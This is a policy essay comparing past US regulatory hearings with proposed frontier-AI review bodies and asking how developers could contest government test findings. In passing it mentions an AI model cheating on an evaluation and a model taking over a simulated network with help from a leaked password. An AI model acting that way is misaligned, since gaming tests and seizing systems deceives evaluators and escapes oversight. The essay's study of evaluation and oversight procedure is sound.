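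By early December, the Commission had announced no fines and no orders to restrict or recall a general-purpose model under the Act. Developers therefore have no precedent for how much evidence the Commission would disclose or how it would treat a disputed test. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the Commission to move on to evaluations and, if necessary, removal from the market and fines.

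The Commission may also struggle to produce strong evidence of its own. The AI Office has about 125 staff, which Benifei considers far too few. AFP reported that the EU took months to test Anthropic's Mythos after the US export controls, and an unnamed EU official said such a delay could happen again. The Commission is building secure test environments so that it doesn't have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Until the Commission can test the newest models promptly, developers may be able to argue that its evidence comes from an older version than the one they want to release.

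## How well have adversarial hearings settled technical disputes in other fields?

Neither American export law nor the EU's AI Act lets a developer cross-examine the people who tested its model before a restriction takes effect. How much the developer loses depends on what cross-examination can achieve in a technical dispute. US agencies have held adversarial hearings over food, drugs, pesticides and reactors for decades. The five examples here are not a representative sample, because lawyers remember the notorious cases. Nobody can rerun a hearing without cross-examination to see whether the result changes, either. But in most of the five cases, the agency's position before the hearing can be compared with its decision afterwards.

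### Peanut butter

In 1958 Procter & Gamble introduced Jif, which contained about 75% peanuts. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) thought this was too little for something called peanut butter. In 1959 it proposed a legal definition that required 95% peanuts, and in 1961 it lowered the figure to 90%. The makers of Skippy and Peter Pan, the two leading brands, wanted 87%. After several drafts and rounds of objections, the FDA held a trial-type hearing from autumn 1965 to spring 1966.

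According to the FDA's *Food Standard Innovations*, the peanut butter hearing took 20 weeks and produced a transcript of nearly 8,000 pages, over a difference of three percentage points. President Carter later complained that the process had taken 12 years and produced a record of over 100,000 pages. The FDA's page count is more believable for the transcript, because Boyce (2016), in *When does it stop being peanut butter?*, cites page 6,252 for testimony three months into the hearing. Carter may have included exhibits and letters, or he may have been wrong.

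Lawyers for the companies and the FDA could cross-examine witnesses, and so could Ruth Desmond, co-founder of a consumer group called the Federation of Homemakers, who took part without a lawyer. Her angriest exchange was with Frederick Stare, a Harvard nutritionist who had testified that it made no nutritional difference whether peanut butter was 97% or 75% peanuts. Desmond asked about his ties to organizations supported by the food industry. A company lawyer called her confused, and the hearing examiner asked her to return to the subject of peanut butter. Boyce writes that hardly anyone in the mid-1960s publicly questioned respected scientists about such conflicts of interest. Cross-examination let Desmond raise a possible source of bias, but Stare's funding had little bearing on what percentage of peanuts the law should require.

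The FDA wanted 90% peanuts before the hearing and still required 90% in its final order of July 1968. The companies then argued in court that the order let manufacturers add peanut oil, so a jar could meet the standard with only 68% peanuts. The Third Circuit noted in *Corn Products Company v. Department of Health Education and Welfare* (1970) that nobody disputed this, but it upheld the order because the FDA could amend it if anyone sold such a product. The judges also accepted that 87% might have been a reasonable standard, but said the choice between reasonable standards belonged to the agency.

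This helps explain why such extensive questioning achieved little. An FDA official summed up the dispute as "when does it stop being peanut butter?" A witness can testify about recipes and what shoppers expect, but answering that question also requires choosing where to draw the line.

### DDT

In January 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) moved to cancel the remaining US registrations of the insecticide DDT. It had to decide whether DDT's benefits justified its risks to wildlife and people. Most of the benefits went to cotton growers, who used about 86% of the DDT applied in the country, according to the EPA's final order.

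The manufacturers asked for a hearing, which lasted from August 1971 to March 1972. The examiner heard 125 witnesses and received 365 exhibits, and the transcript ran to over 9,000 pages. The manufacturers, the EPA's lawyers, the Agriculture Department (which defended DDT) and the Environmental Defense Fund (which opposed it) could all cross-examine witnesses.

On April 25, 1972, the examiner, Edmund Sweeney, sided with the manufacturers. He found that DDT was not a cancer hazard to humans and that the uses at issue did not harm birds or fish. William Ruckelshaus, the head of the EPA, overruled him and cancelled the registrations. Environmental Law Reporter (1974) dates the order June 14, but the EPA's list of documents dates the opinion June 30. Ruckelshaus probably announced the decision on June 14.

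Unlike Sweeney, Ruckelshaus had not watched the witnesses under cross-examination. EPA staff summarised the evidence for him, and the D.C. Circuit later let the agency withhold those summaries from the manufacturers. A lawyer who had caught a witness in a mistake therefore could not check whether the summaries mentioned it.

Still, the hearing wasn't necessarily worthless. Ruckelshaus gave more weight than Sweeney to the long-term danger of a chemical that persists in the environment for years, and he thought cotton farmers could switch to other pesticides. How much risk to accept was partly a policy judgment, and hearing seven months of testimony gave Sweeney no special authority to make it. The hearing also produced a full public record, which the D.C. Circuit judges could use to check Ruckelshaus's reasons when they upheld the ban in December 1973.

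### Aspartame

The FDA first approved aspartame, an artificial sweetener, in July 1974. Two objectors feared that it could damage the brain. In November 1975, according to the FDA's timeline, they agreed to take their case to a Public Board of Inquiry, a panel of outside scientists that replaced the usual trial-type hearing.

The board did not meet until January 1980, because the FDA had found problems in the studies that the manufacturer, G.D. Searle, had submitted. Investigators first examined the records of 15 studies. According to the GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, university pathologists reviewed 12 of the studies and found many small discrepancies, but few if any that would significantly affect the results.

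The board's three members, all university scientists, did most of the questioning themselves. Other participants could ask questions if the chair thought it would help. The board rejected the claim about brain damage but voted 3–0 against approval because Searle's rat studies had not ruled out brain tumours.

A new commissioner, Arthur Hull Hayes, rejected the board's advice and approved aspartame in July 1981. UPI (1987) reported that three statisticians on his six-member advisory team had agreed with the board that Searle had not proved the sweetener safe. Hayes had a Japanese rat study that was not available to the board.

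Much of the scientific argument was about how often brain tumours arise spontaneously in the strain of rat that Searle used. The FDA's *Aspartame* (1981), which contains Hayes's decision, has a separate section on this. If many untreated rats develop tumours, a given number in treated rats is less alarming. Specialists can argue about that rate by exchanging tables and references, and a lawyer's cross-examination would probably add little.

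The board's questioning may have changed its recommendation, since the FDA had approved aspartame before the objections, but it did not change the final result. However, Hayes had to explain publicly why he disagreed with the board, and critics could compare his reasons with its report.

### Makena

The drug Makena was meant to prevent premature births. The FDA approved it in 2011 based on a small trial, on condition that the manufacturer run a larger one to confirm the benefit. In the larger trial of about 1,700 women, 11.0% of those on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 11.5% of those on a placebo.

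The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval in October 2020, and the manufacturer, Covis, requested a hearing. The hearing took place online from October 17 to 19, 2022. FDA rules allowed the presiding officer, a committee of outside advisers, and up to three representatives of each side to question any speaker. The committee voted 14–1 for withdrawal.

The FDA's commissioner and chief scientist then reviewed the written submissions, the transcript and the presiding officer's report. They withdrew approval of Makena and eight generic versions as of April 6, 2023 (FDA, 2023). Fortune (2023) reported that this was the first time the agency had formally forced off the market a drug that it had approved on promising early data. In earlier cases, the manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs themselves once the FDA made its intentions clear.

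The final decision matched the center's proposal, so there is no sign that questioning changed it. Covis's best argument was that the women in the larger trial had been at lower risk than those in the first. That objection is sensible, but it is better tested by checking whether the higher-risk women in the larger trial benefited than by questioning a witness. Covis also had access to both trials, so it did not need cross-examination to find out how they had been run.

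### Nuclear reactors

Until February 2004, hearings on US reactor licences resembled federal trials, with discovery (compulsory exchange of evidence) and cross-examination, according to NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power. The applicant, the regulator's staff and any opponents the licensing board admitted as parties could question witnesses. Their disputes ranged from earthquake risk to construction quality, so the hearings varied in length and outcome.

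Hearings did occasionally change decisions. In January 1984 a licensing board refused to let the Byron nuclear plant in Illinois operate because it lacked confidence in the checks on contractors' work. After further hearings, the board approved the plant later that year. It's impossible to separate the effect of cross-examination from that of the other evidence, but the dispute suited cross-examination well because it was about what people had done on a building site.

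The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed a major revision of its hearing rules in April 2001, and the new rules took effect on February 13, 2004. In most licensing cases, parties must now disclose relevant documents automatically. The licensing board questions witnesses, and the parties can suggest questions. A party can cross-examine a witness only if the board considers this necessary for an adequate record. The NRC kept full trial procedures for disputes about a past event that depend on an eyewitness's credibility or somebody's motives.

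The consumer group Public Citizen and the Nuclear Information and Resource Service sued over the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC's) rules limiting discovery and cross-examination. They argued that the NRC had assumed, without support, that these procedures were unimportant. The First Circuit upheld the rules in *Citizens Awareness Network Inc v. United States* (2004). As Public Citizen emphasised, though, the NRC had to make concessions about the rules' scope, and the court left room for new challenges if the agency's practice failed to bring out the facts. The ruling means that an agency can lawfully limit cross-examination, but the court did not have to decide whether reactor decisions got better or worse afterwards.

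### How much of the delay came from the hearings?

For the four disputes that ended in a single decision, the hearing's share of the total time varied widely.

| Dispute | From | Final agency decision | Length of hearing | Share of total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peanut butter | July 1959 | July 1968 | 20 weeks | about 4% |
| DDT | January 1971 | June 1972 | 7 months | about 40% |
| Aspartame | November 1975 | July 1981 | 3 days | under 1% |
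| Makena | October 2020 | April 2023 | 3 days | under 1% |

The trial-type hearings lasted months and the more scientific ones lasted days, but a short hearing did not always lead to a quick decision. The FDA took 30 months to decide on Makena, while the EPA took 17 months to decide on DDT. In the peanut butter case, more than two years passed between the end of the hearing and the order.

These shares somewhat understate the time a hearing takes, because they leave out the parties' preparation. Agencies may also write longer decisions when they expect a court challenge. Still, a developer that gave up cross-examination to get a faster decision would need deadlines for the other stages too.

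### Kantrowitz's science court

In 1967 the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz proposed an institution that would settle scientific disputes without deciding what to do about them. People came to call it the science court. A presidential advisory group recommended an experiment with it in 1976, at a time when, as Jurs (2010), in *Science Court*, explains, many people worried about partisan influence on science. It would have worked roughly like this:

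1. Scientists on each side of a dispute act as advocates and list the factual claims that matter to their case.
2. Each side accepts or challenges the other's claims. Any claim that nobody challenges counts as established.
3. The advocates argue over the remaining claims and cross-examine each other before a panel of scientist judges, who know enough science to follow the argument but have no stake in it.
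4. The judges publish what they consider known and what remains uncertain.

Kantrowitz (1977), in *Science Court Experiment*, wanted science court judges to make no policy decisions or recommendations, so that elected officials and others without scientific training could decide policy on the basis of reliable facts.

No federal agency adopted the full scheme. In 1977, the governor of Minnesota tried to arrange a science court for a dispute over a power line, but the two sides couldn't agree on what it should cover. Of the five proceedings, the aspartame board came closest to a science court, although it also advised on whether to approve the product.

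Critics mainly doubted that anyone could separate facts from values so neatly. The law on food additives required a reasonable certainty of no harm, so two scientists could agree on how many rats had tumours and still disagree about whether the sweetener had passed, because one wanted more certainty than the other. The philosopher Zeynep Pamuk, interviewed in Undark's *Zeynep Pamuk on the Case for Creating Science Courts* (2022), likes the idea of a science court but rejects Kantrowitz's strict division between facts and values, and would have ordinary citizens serve as the jury.

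Mazur (1981) thought other procedures would face the same difficulty and also need some kind of referee to separate the two kinds of disagreement. He doubted a referee could do this, because the adversaries are usually hostile and the referee has no power to make them cooperate. An agency that runs a science court could give the referee that power by disregarding claims that a side refuses to state clearly.

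A science court for AI could decide whether a model took over a simulated network in three of ten runs and whether a leaked password had helped it, but those facts alone would not be enough to decide whether the model should be released to the public.

Critics also feared that a science court would reward advocacy. An advocate trying to win may leave out an awkward result or exaggerate a small error on the other side, and the judges may favour the better speaker. Scientists, by contrast, usually settle disagreements by collecting more data. Kantrowitz's supporters could reply that experts already argue for their side when they advise officials in private, where nobody rebuts them. Martin (1977), in *The Proposed "Science Court"*, defended Kantrowitz's model with some refinements, though he too asked whether it was worth the trouble.

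This objection is weaker for AI models than it was for sweeteners. A long-term rat study takes about two years, so the aspartame board could only recommend more research. Judges who doubted a claim about an AI model could often order another test and have the result within days. Advocates would gain less from clever argument, at least on questions that a new test could answer.

### What cross-examination is good for

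Federal law has never guaranteed unlimited cross-examination. Williams (1975) explains in *"Hybrid Rulemaking" under the Administrative Procedure Act* that parties to a formal hearing can conduct as much as a full and true disclosure of the facts requires. Lawyers have disagreed ever since about how much cross-examination that standard allows.

Defenders of cross-examination point out that written evidence lets a witness choose what to discuss. Under questioning, she may have to admit that she did not see the event herself, made an assumption her written evidence doesn't mention, or is paid by one side. The law professor Aaron Nielson argues that formal hearings can help agencies make better rules in some situations. The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, adds in its summary of his study that delay can be justified and that agencies can manage it. In 2011 a House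 subcommittee considered reviving trial-like procedures (House Judiciary Committee, *Formal Rulemaking and Judicial Review*, 2011), but Congress did not require them.

A dispute over nuclear waste shows why predictions are harder for hearings to settle. In the 1970s the government relied heavily on a 20-page statement by one official, Frank Pittman, about how safely the country would dispose of spent reactor fuel. Environmental groups could not cross-examine him. The D.C. Circuit found the procedure inadequate, but in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court ruled that judges generally cannot demand more procedure than the law requires.

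The United States still has no permanent repository for that fuel, so Pittman's optimism deserved hard questions. Cross-examination might have brought out his assumptions about when a repository would open, but it could not have shown how the waste would behave over thousands of years. A better way to test that would have been to have rival experts run the same calculations with different assumptions and compare the results.

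The same applies to most statistical disputes. A good lawyer can get an honest expert to admit that her estimate is uncertain, but the admission doesn't show how much the uncertainty matters. An hour of questions about the scoring rule would have revealed less than METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring cheating. Some experts whose work is sound also perform badly under cross-examination.

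Within the government, the trend has been towards written evidence with limited questioning. In 1971 the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises agencies on procedure, reported a general consensus that the FDA's trial-type rulemaking had "worked poorly". ACUS's *Rulemaking on a Record by the Food and Drug Administration* (1971) blamed legal requirements that were unsuited to making general rules, but also the FDA's failure to use methods that other agencies had adopted. It recommended several changes:

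- Before the hearing, each side should name its witnesses, summarise what they will say and let the others copy its documents.
- The examiner should then write down exactly what the parties disagree about.
- Witnesses should normally give their main evidence in writing.
- Lawyers should cross-examine only on the listed disagreements, unless something unexpected comes up.

The FDA's current rules, *21 C.F.R. Subpart E—Hearing Procedures*, follow similar reasoning. They allow oral cross-examination if it is the most effective way to clarify a point, or if other methods are insufficient and refusing would harm the party that requested it.

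The FDA's well-known peanut butter hearing is a poor argument against giving an AI developer a hearing. The FDA was writing a rule for a whole industry, so many companies had something to say and the central issue was a policy choice. A finding about one model affects mainly one company, and some of the disputed facts concern a single test. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) criticized the use of trial-type procedures to make general rules, and its criticism doesn't necessarily apply to decisions about one product.

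The NRC's division of cases seems a better guide. Questioning under oath can help when the dispute is about what somebody did and why, especially if the documents are incomplete. For example, a developer might suspect that an engineer left a password on a test machine, that an assessor changed the scoring rule after seeing the results, or that a political official asked for a different conclusion. For disputes about the token budget, the sample size or the amount of uplift, written exchanges, new test runs and a panel of specialists would probably serve both sides better.

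### When the government runs the test

In most of the five proceedings, the company that made the product held the important data. Searle had paid for the aspartame studies, Makena's manufacturers had run the confirmatory trial, and power companies knew their reactors better than anyone else. Hearings and audits helped outsiders check a company that had an interest in a favourable result. When a government tests an AI model, the government holds much of the important data, so the developer is the one asking to see the records.

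The FDA collected some of its own evidence about peanut butter by surveying manufacturers in 1963 and 1965, and concluded that most of them already used 90% peanuts. The companies could attack these surveys and offer their own, and several competing surveys went into the record. An AI developer can likewise run its own tests, because it has the model. But unless the government shares its test set-up, a different result may only mean that the two sides ran different tests.

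ACUS advised the FDA to give participants the unprivileged factual information in its files that related to the hearing, and to treat disclosure as "presumptively required in every case". The exceptions were trade secrets and internal memoranda whose release would seriously hinder the agency's work. If the FDA withheld a document, it was to provide a summary or excerpts where it could. An AI assessor that followed this advice would normally release its logs, prompts and scoring records but could keep staff discussions private. Classified evidence would still need separate arrangements.

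The audit of Searle's studies may be a more useful precedent than any of the five hearings. Outside pathologists examined the records before the board discussed what they meant. If a neutral expert first checked the records of an AI test, the parties could then argue only about how to interpret them. The aspartame audit took years, but engineers can copy and search the digital records of an AI test, so checking them should take much less time.

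Government scientists would also become witnesses in disputes over their own work. They might record their methods carefully and fix the scoring rule in advance, but they might also avoid writing down doubts that a developer's lawyer could quote later. If an agency has only a few people able to run difficult cyber tests, the time they spend preparing testimony could delay the testing of other models.

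Someone other than the assessor should probably decide the case. ACUS recommended that FDA lawyers and staff who had argued for a rule at a hearing take no part in drafting the final order. In the Makena case, the FDA's drug center argued for withdrawal, and the commissioner and chief scientist decided. They all worked for the same agency, but their roles were still more separate than in Anthropic's case, where Commerce Secretary Lutnick both imposed and lifted the order on Fable 5.

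Separation doesn't guarantee that the person who hears the evidence has the final word. The DDT manufacturers convinced the examiner, and the opponents of aspartame convinced three scientists, but both lost when the head of the agency disagreed. A developer should ask who can overrule a hearing officer or panel. There is a good case for letting an accountable official make the final decision about what risk is acceptable. But an official who rejects a factual conclusion, such as that the model had been given the password, should have to identify the evidence for her own.

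If developers win the right to question government testers, groups that consider a model too dangerous will have a reasonable claim to question the developers. In the reactor cases, opponents of the plants were the ones who fought to keep cross-examination, and Desmond wanted a stricter standard than the FDA did.

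## What review bodies have been proposed, and what could a developer contest before them?

Researchers, members of Congress and two leading developers have proposed ways to review frontier models in the United States. They disagree mainly about whether a reviewer should be able to stop a release, and have paid much less attention to what happens when a developer thinks the reviewer is wrong. Anthropic and OpenAI both want compulsory evaluations, for instance, but neither company's proposal would entitle a developer to a retest or a hearing before the agency.

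### An approval board

*Certified Safe* is an early design for a regulator with a veto. When *Certified Safe* (2024) came out, no existing model was large enough to fall under its rules. Under its scheme, nobody could release a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations until a new regulator, the Federal AI Administration, had approved it. The procedure is based on the one that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) uses to certify new types of aircraft:

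1. The developer reports how much computing power it plans to use.
2. It applies for permission to train the model, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. While training is under way, the regulator draws up a list of requirements and the developer plans tests to show that the model meets them. Each side has a say in the other's document.
4. The developer runs the tests. The regulator watches some of them, repeats a sample and can add tests of its own.
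5. After release, the regulator continues to inspect the developer and can suspend or revoke its approval.

At each stage up to release, a board decides whether the project can continue. Its members are independent machine-learning experts, the regulator's officials assigned to the project and any consultants the board wants.

A developer would raise most of its objections before it knew the test results. It could argue about the token budget and the scoring rule while the two sides were planning the tests, when neither could tell which choice would favour it. Aircraft makers already work this way. FAA rules require a twin-engine airliner to be able to climb at a gradient of at least 1.2% at a specified point after take-off, so the required gradient is settled before the test flight.

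If the board cannot confirm that a model meets a requirement, it can ask for more tests or arguments, or conclude that the model fails. The developer may then ask to change the model or the conditions of release. Changing the model means repeating many of the tests, so a developer may prefer to offer it to fewer users.

These certification steps provide no way to appeal the board's decisions, and some board members would judge work they had supervised. A developer that misses a date in the agreed schedule risks delaying its approval, but the steps set no consequence for the regulator if it is late.

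The scheme also depends on better tests than evaluators have now. *Certified Safe* calls a requirement untenable unless a test exists, or soon will, that rarely fails compliant models or passes non-compliant ones. By that standard, a developer could object to many requirements about biological weapons, because the largest trial of novices described earlier could not establish whether AI helped them. The regulator could reply that *Certified Safe* also lets developers meet a more abstract requirement with an argument that draws on several experiments.

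### Compulsory tests with no pass mark

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill by Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would have the Energy Department test models above the same 10²⁶ threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the model's weights and training data. Anyone who released a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

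The bill sets no standard that a model must meet before release, so a developer that had cooperated fully could apparently release its model even if the department thought it extremely dangerous. The department would give the developer a formal report on the risks it had found, but the bill provides no retest, hearing or appeal.

The bill also sets no deadline for finishing a test and doesn't explain when a developer has done enough to count as taking part. An official who disliked the results could keep asking for more material. The developer would then be arguing about whether the department needed the material rather than whether the model was dangerous. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) called the bill a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was certain to become active regulation. A longer draft from Senator Blackburn's office has sections with the same titles as the bill's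 main provisions, so the idea may survive even if this bill fails.

The bill's definition of an adverse incident could also cause disputes, because it includes a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. A developer would struggle to reproduce a forecast of its model's effect on wages the way it could rerun a test of whether the model can break into a network.

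OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for a federal law, would leave the release decision to the developer. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend changes but not approve or block a release. The developer would publish CAISI's findings and explain how it had responded. If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, the developer could release the model without penalty. The blueprint does not specify how long that deadline would be.

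A developer that disagreed with CAISI could therefore publish its objections and go ahead with the release. For many disputes this would be faster than any appeal. But the blueprint does not require CAISI to share its logs, so the developer might have to answer a public finding without being able to check it. It also proposes giving CAISI classified computing facilities but does not explain how a developer would publish findings that rest on classified tests.

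Even without a veto, a finding could also harm the developer. OpenAI wants companies to remain liable for severe harms, and a plaintiff's lawyer would quote a CAISI warning that the developer had ignored. OpenAI also suggests that CAISI's director report directly to the commerce secretary or another cabinet official. Its blueprint proposes nothing to stop a commerce secretary from using a CAISI finding to impose export controls like those on Fable 5.

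A developer may find it harder to sue over an advisory finding than over a ban. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court held that judges can generally review an agency's action under the Administrative Procedure Act only if it is final, which means, among other things, that it has legal consequences. A report that leaves the developer free to release its model may not qualify. The developer's best reply would be that, in the same case, the Court allowed a challenge to a formally advisory opinion on endangered fish because the opinion largely determined, in practice, what another agency did.

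### Private assessors and an emergency order

A draft bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would rely on private assessors. They published the draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, to get comments before introducing it (Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI*, 2026). CAISI would license "independent verification organizations" to assess how developers manage catastrophic risks (Trahan's office, *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*). Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to hire one.

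Federal and state attorneys general could seek injunctions and fines of up to $1 million a day, so a developer accused of breaking the rules could defend itself in court. The summary mentions no approval before release, and no retest, agency hearing or appeal against an assessor's report.

In July, the two representatives introduced a separate bill with text for one part of the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps the private assessors and lets the commerce secretary stop a model in an emergency.

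The compulsory assessments cover only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the developer and the Commerce Department at the same time. The report must describe the methods, the material reviewed, any limits on access and the weaknesses found. The developer has 14 days to reply, and the assessor has seven more days to judge the reply.

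This is better notice than Anthropic got over Fable 5, but the developer must use its reply to describe what it has done or will do to carry out the assessor's recommendations. It could add that the assessor had tested an old checkpoint, but the assessor would then be deciding only whether the developer's actions are adequate, not whether the original finding was right.

Under the bill, a new under secretary for AI security in the Commerce Department could order another assessment to "reproduce or validate" a finding. This is close to a retest, but developers would have no right to demand it. The bill also provides for expert panels to advise on assessors' licences. Congress could fairly easily let developers request a repeat assessment and have such a panel settle disputes over the results.

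An assessor has reason to be cautious. It can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix. The bill lists no equivalent penalty for false alarms, although an assessor can lose its licence for using obsolete methods or departing from its approved plan.

The emergency power covers more developers than the assessments do. It allows the secretary to suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". It applies to any developer that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, so a smaller company could receive an order without having had an assessor's report.

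The secretary must give the facts and main reasons for a final order in writing. A provisional order needs only a preliminary basis. Any order must describe with reasonable particularity where the risk comes from and set out the criteria for lifting the restriction. Both kinds take effect as soon as the developer receives them, and the bill provides for setting them aside, limiting them or suspending them.

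If the secretary has published test methods that bear on the danger, he must apply them before making his finding and include the results, which the developer could then check. But if he has published no methods, he doesn't have to prepare a technical assessment, which gives him a reason not to publish any.

Several of the bill's definitions would matter in a dispute:

- A catastrophic risk has to involve death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to property, from a single incident. The developer can argue that a successful test does not imply harm on that scale.
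- Help with a weapon counts only if it is "not publicly available". A developer could cite this if rival models on the market gave the same help. However, a separate exclusion for publicly accessible information requires a source other than a general-purpose AI model, so the government could answer that matching GPT-5.5 is no defence.
- An assessor has to weigh a model's expected benefits against its risks. A developer could use this to argue that its model helps defenders find software flaws. The definition of imminent catastrophic risk does not mention benefits, so the same argument might not defeat an emergency order.

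### An agency that goes to court

Anthropic published its Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint and two days before the government's order against Fable 5. The framework proposes that developers test their own models for four catastrophic risks and hire at least one independent evaluator, who would publish a review (Anthropic, 2026). A government agency would read the results. The framework gives several options for the agency's power to act.

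In one option, the agency could act only on specific grounds:

- The developer had not completed or published the required documents.
- The evaluator was not independent or qualified enough.
- The evaluator had too little time or access to do the job properly.
- The developer's own risk assessment or the independent evaluation had found a significant risk of catastrophic harm, even with the safeguards in place.

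Under the framework, the agency could not act on its own assessment of the risk. Had it applied to the Fable 5 dispute, the commerce secretary would have needed a qualified independent evaluator to confirm the danger. Amazon's report would not have counted, because the framework excludes evaluators with a financial interest in the developer and Amazon is a large investor in Anthropic.

The same limit could leave officials unable to act on a danger they found themselves. The limit could also disappear, since Anthropic suggests that a government body might eventually replace the independent evaluators. The government's own test would then be enough to trigger its power to act.

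Another option would require the agency to sue. A judge would decide whether to impose a fine, bar the developer from releasing further models, or restrict one already in use. If a catastrophe seemed imminent, the restriction could take effect before the judge ruled and lapse after a set period unless a court upheld it. This resembles the rule in *Freedman v. Maryland*, which required the censor to go to court promptly. The framework also suggests fast judicial review and equal treatment of models with equivalent capabilities. Under an equal-treatment rule, Anthropic could have used its comparison of Fable 5 with OpenAI's and other American models as a legal argument as well as a technical one.

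Anthropic's framework calls for "procedural, judicial, and structural" safeguards, but the phrase refers to the agency's power to update the rules. The framework describes the judicial safeguards in the most detail. On procedure, it asks for a fact-based and consistent review but does not mention notice, access to the evaluator's logs, a retest or an agency hearing. The main structural protection would be dividing the work among evaluator, agency and court, if lawmakers chose those options.

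It's also unclear how the framework would stop a first release. It requires a risk report every six months and a system card (a public summary of a model's tests and risks) when a developer releases a significantly more capable model. But it doesn't require the independent evaluator to finish reviewing a new model before release, and the ban it lists applies to "further" models after a violation. Anthropic's companion piece, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, says the government should be able to block dangerous deployments. Fatima Faisal Khan of the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, identifies the piece as an essay by Amodei and describes Anthropic's proposal as FAA-style testing, in which the government could block or reverse deployments that fail the tests (Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). The framework is more tentative and suggests that policymakers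 could start with a lighter approach.

### The proposals compared

| Question | *Certified Safe* | Hawley–Blumenthal bill | OpenAI | Great American AI Act summary | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Developer, with checks by the regulator | Energy Department | CAISI | Licensed private assessors | Licensed private assessors | Developer and independent evaluator |
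| Who decides on release? | Certification board | Developer, if it takes part in testing | Developer | Developer | Developer, unless the commerce secretary intervenes | Developer, unless an agency or court intervenes |
| Can the government block release? | Yes | Only if the developer doesn't take part | No | Through an injunction for breaking the rules | Yes, for imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, in some options |
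| What evidence does the developer see? | Requirements and tests, agreed in advance | Formal report | CAISI's findings | Not mentioned | Assessor's report, and reasons for an order | Evaluator's published review |
| Retest or hearing? | Board can ask for more tests | None | None described | Not mentioned | Under secretary can order a repeat assessment | None described |
| Deadline? | Negotiated schedule | None for the tests | Set by law, length left open | Not mentioned | 14 days to reply to an assessor | None for the review |
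| Appeal? | None in the certification steps | None | None described | Not mentioned | Provisions for setting orders aside | Fast court review, as an option |

If a proposal includes no appeal, a developer might still be able to sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Neither company proposes an appeal within the government like the one De Mooy suggested for the current US review.

### The case against a gate

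People who oppose an "FDA for AI" object to any agency that has to approve a model before the public can use it. One of their best arguments is that officials who want to protect their careers will delay too much, even if they are honest and competent. If an agency approves a model that then helps someone attack a hospital, everyone will know whom to blame, but if it delays a model that would have helped the hospital fix its software, nobody may ever find out.

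Drug regulation offers some evidence for the critics' worry that a short, limited review can grow into a long one. In 1938, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling new drugs and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse an unsafe one. In 1962 it extended this to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness, as *Certified Safe* recounts. The economist Sam Peltzman estimated in 1973 that the 1962 law had cut the number of new drugs by more than half. Other economists attributed part of the fall to other causes, since fewer new drugs were also appearing in other countries.

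Critics can also point to how undeveloped the tests are. Khan, who is not arguing against a gate, notes that evaluators have no agreed methods for measuring even cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, and that the methods for loss of control are less developed still. If an advisory body chooses a bad scoring rule, the developer gets an embarrassing report, but the same mistake by an agency with a veto deprives the public of a useful product and may cost the developer months of sales.

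A veto also lets officials punish companies they dislike. A judge has ruled that one of the supply-chain designations of Anthropic was retaliation. An official with the power to approve models could retaliate less visibly, by asking for one more test. OpenAI warns against a "single institutional gatekeeper" for evaluations and wants companies to remain free to use other testers.

Finally, large companies can afford a long approval process better than small ones. Khan compares even OpenAI's audits and evaluations to a tollbooth that a startup reaches as it enters the frontier tier. High thresholds reduce this problem: few startups would come near the revenue and spending levels at which the FRONTIER Act requires a company to hire an assessor. But thresholds based on company size can miss a small developer with a very dangerous model.

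### The case for a gate

Supporters of a gate also draw a lesson from drug regulation. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after checking its flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not whether it was poisonous. The medicine contained a toxic chemical used as antifreeze and killed more than 100 people. In the early 1960s, the FDA medical officer Frances Kelsey refused to approve thalidomide, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. *Certified Safe* reports seventeen affected births in the United States, compared with thousands abroad. Neither liability nor a published warning could have undone those injuries.

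Khan makes the same objection to OpenAI's blueprint. She argues that disclosure and liability may be enough for most risks, but that paying damages after a biological attack does not reverse it. She thinks that without a veto, CAISI would work like a well-funded government team of testers whose results the company has to publish. She especially criticizes the deadline rule, because it would let developers release models without a completed evaluation when CAISI was most overloaded.

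OpenAI can reply that, without such a rule, a slow or understaffed agency could block a model by doing nothing. Khan proposes a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. This seems a better compromise if the agency can use it only once and has to explain the delay, since the developer would still know the longest it could have to wait before releasing the model.

OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for CAISI to help prevent harm rather than rely mainly on accountability afterwards. An evaluator can do that by persuading the developer to fix a problem, but if the developer refuses, OpenAI's blueprint leaves only accountability afterwards.

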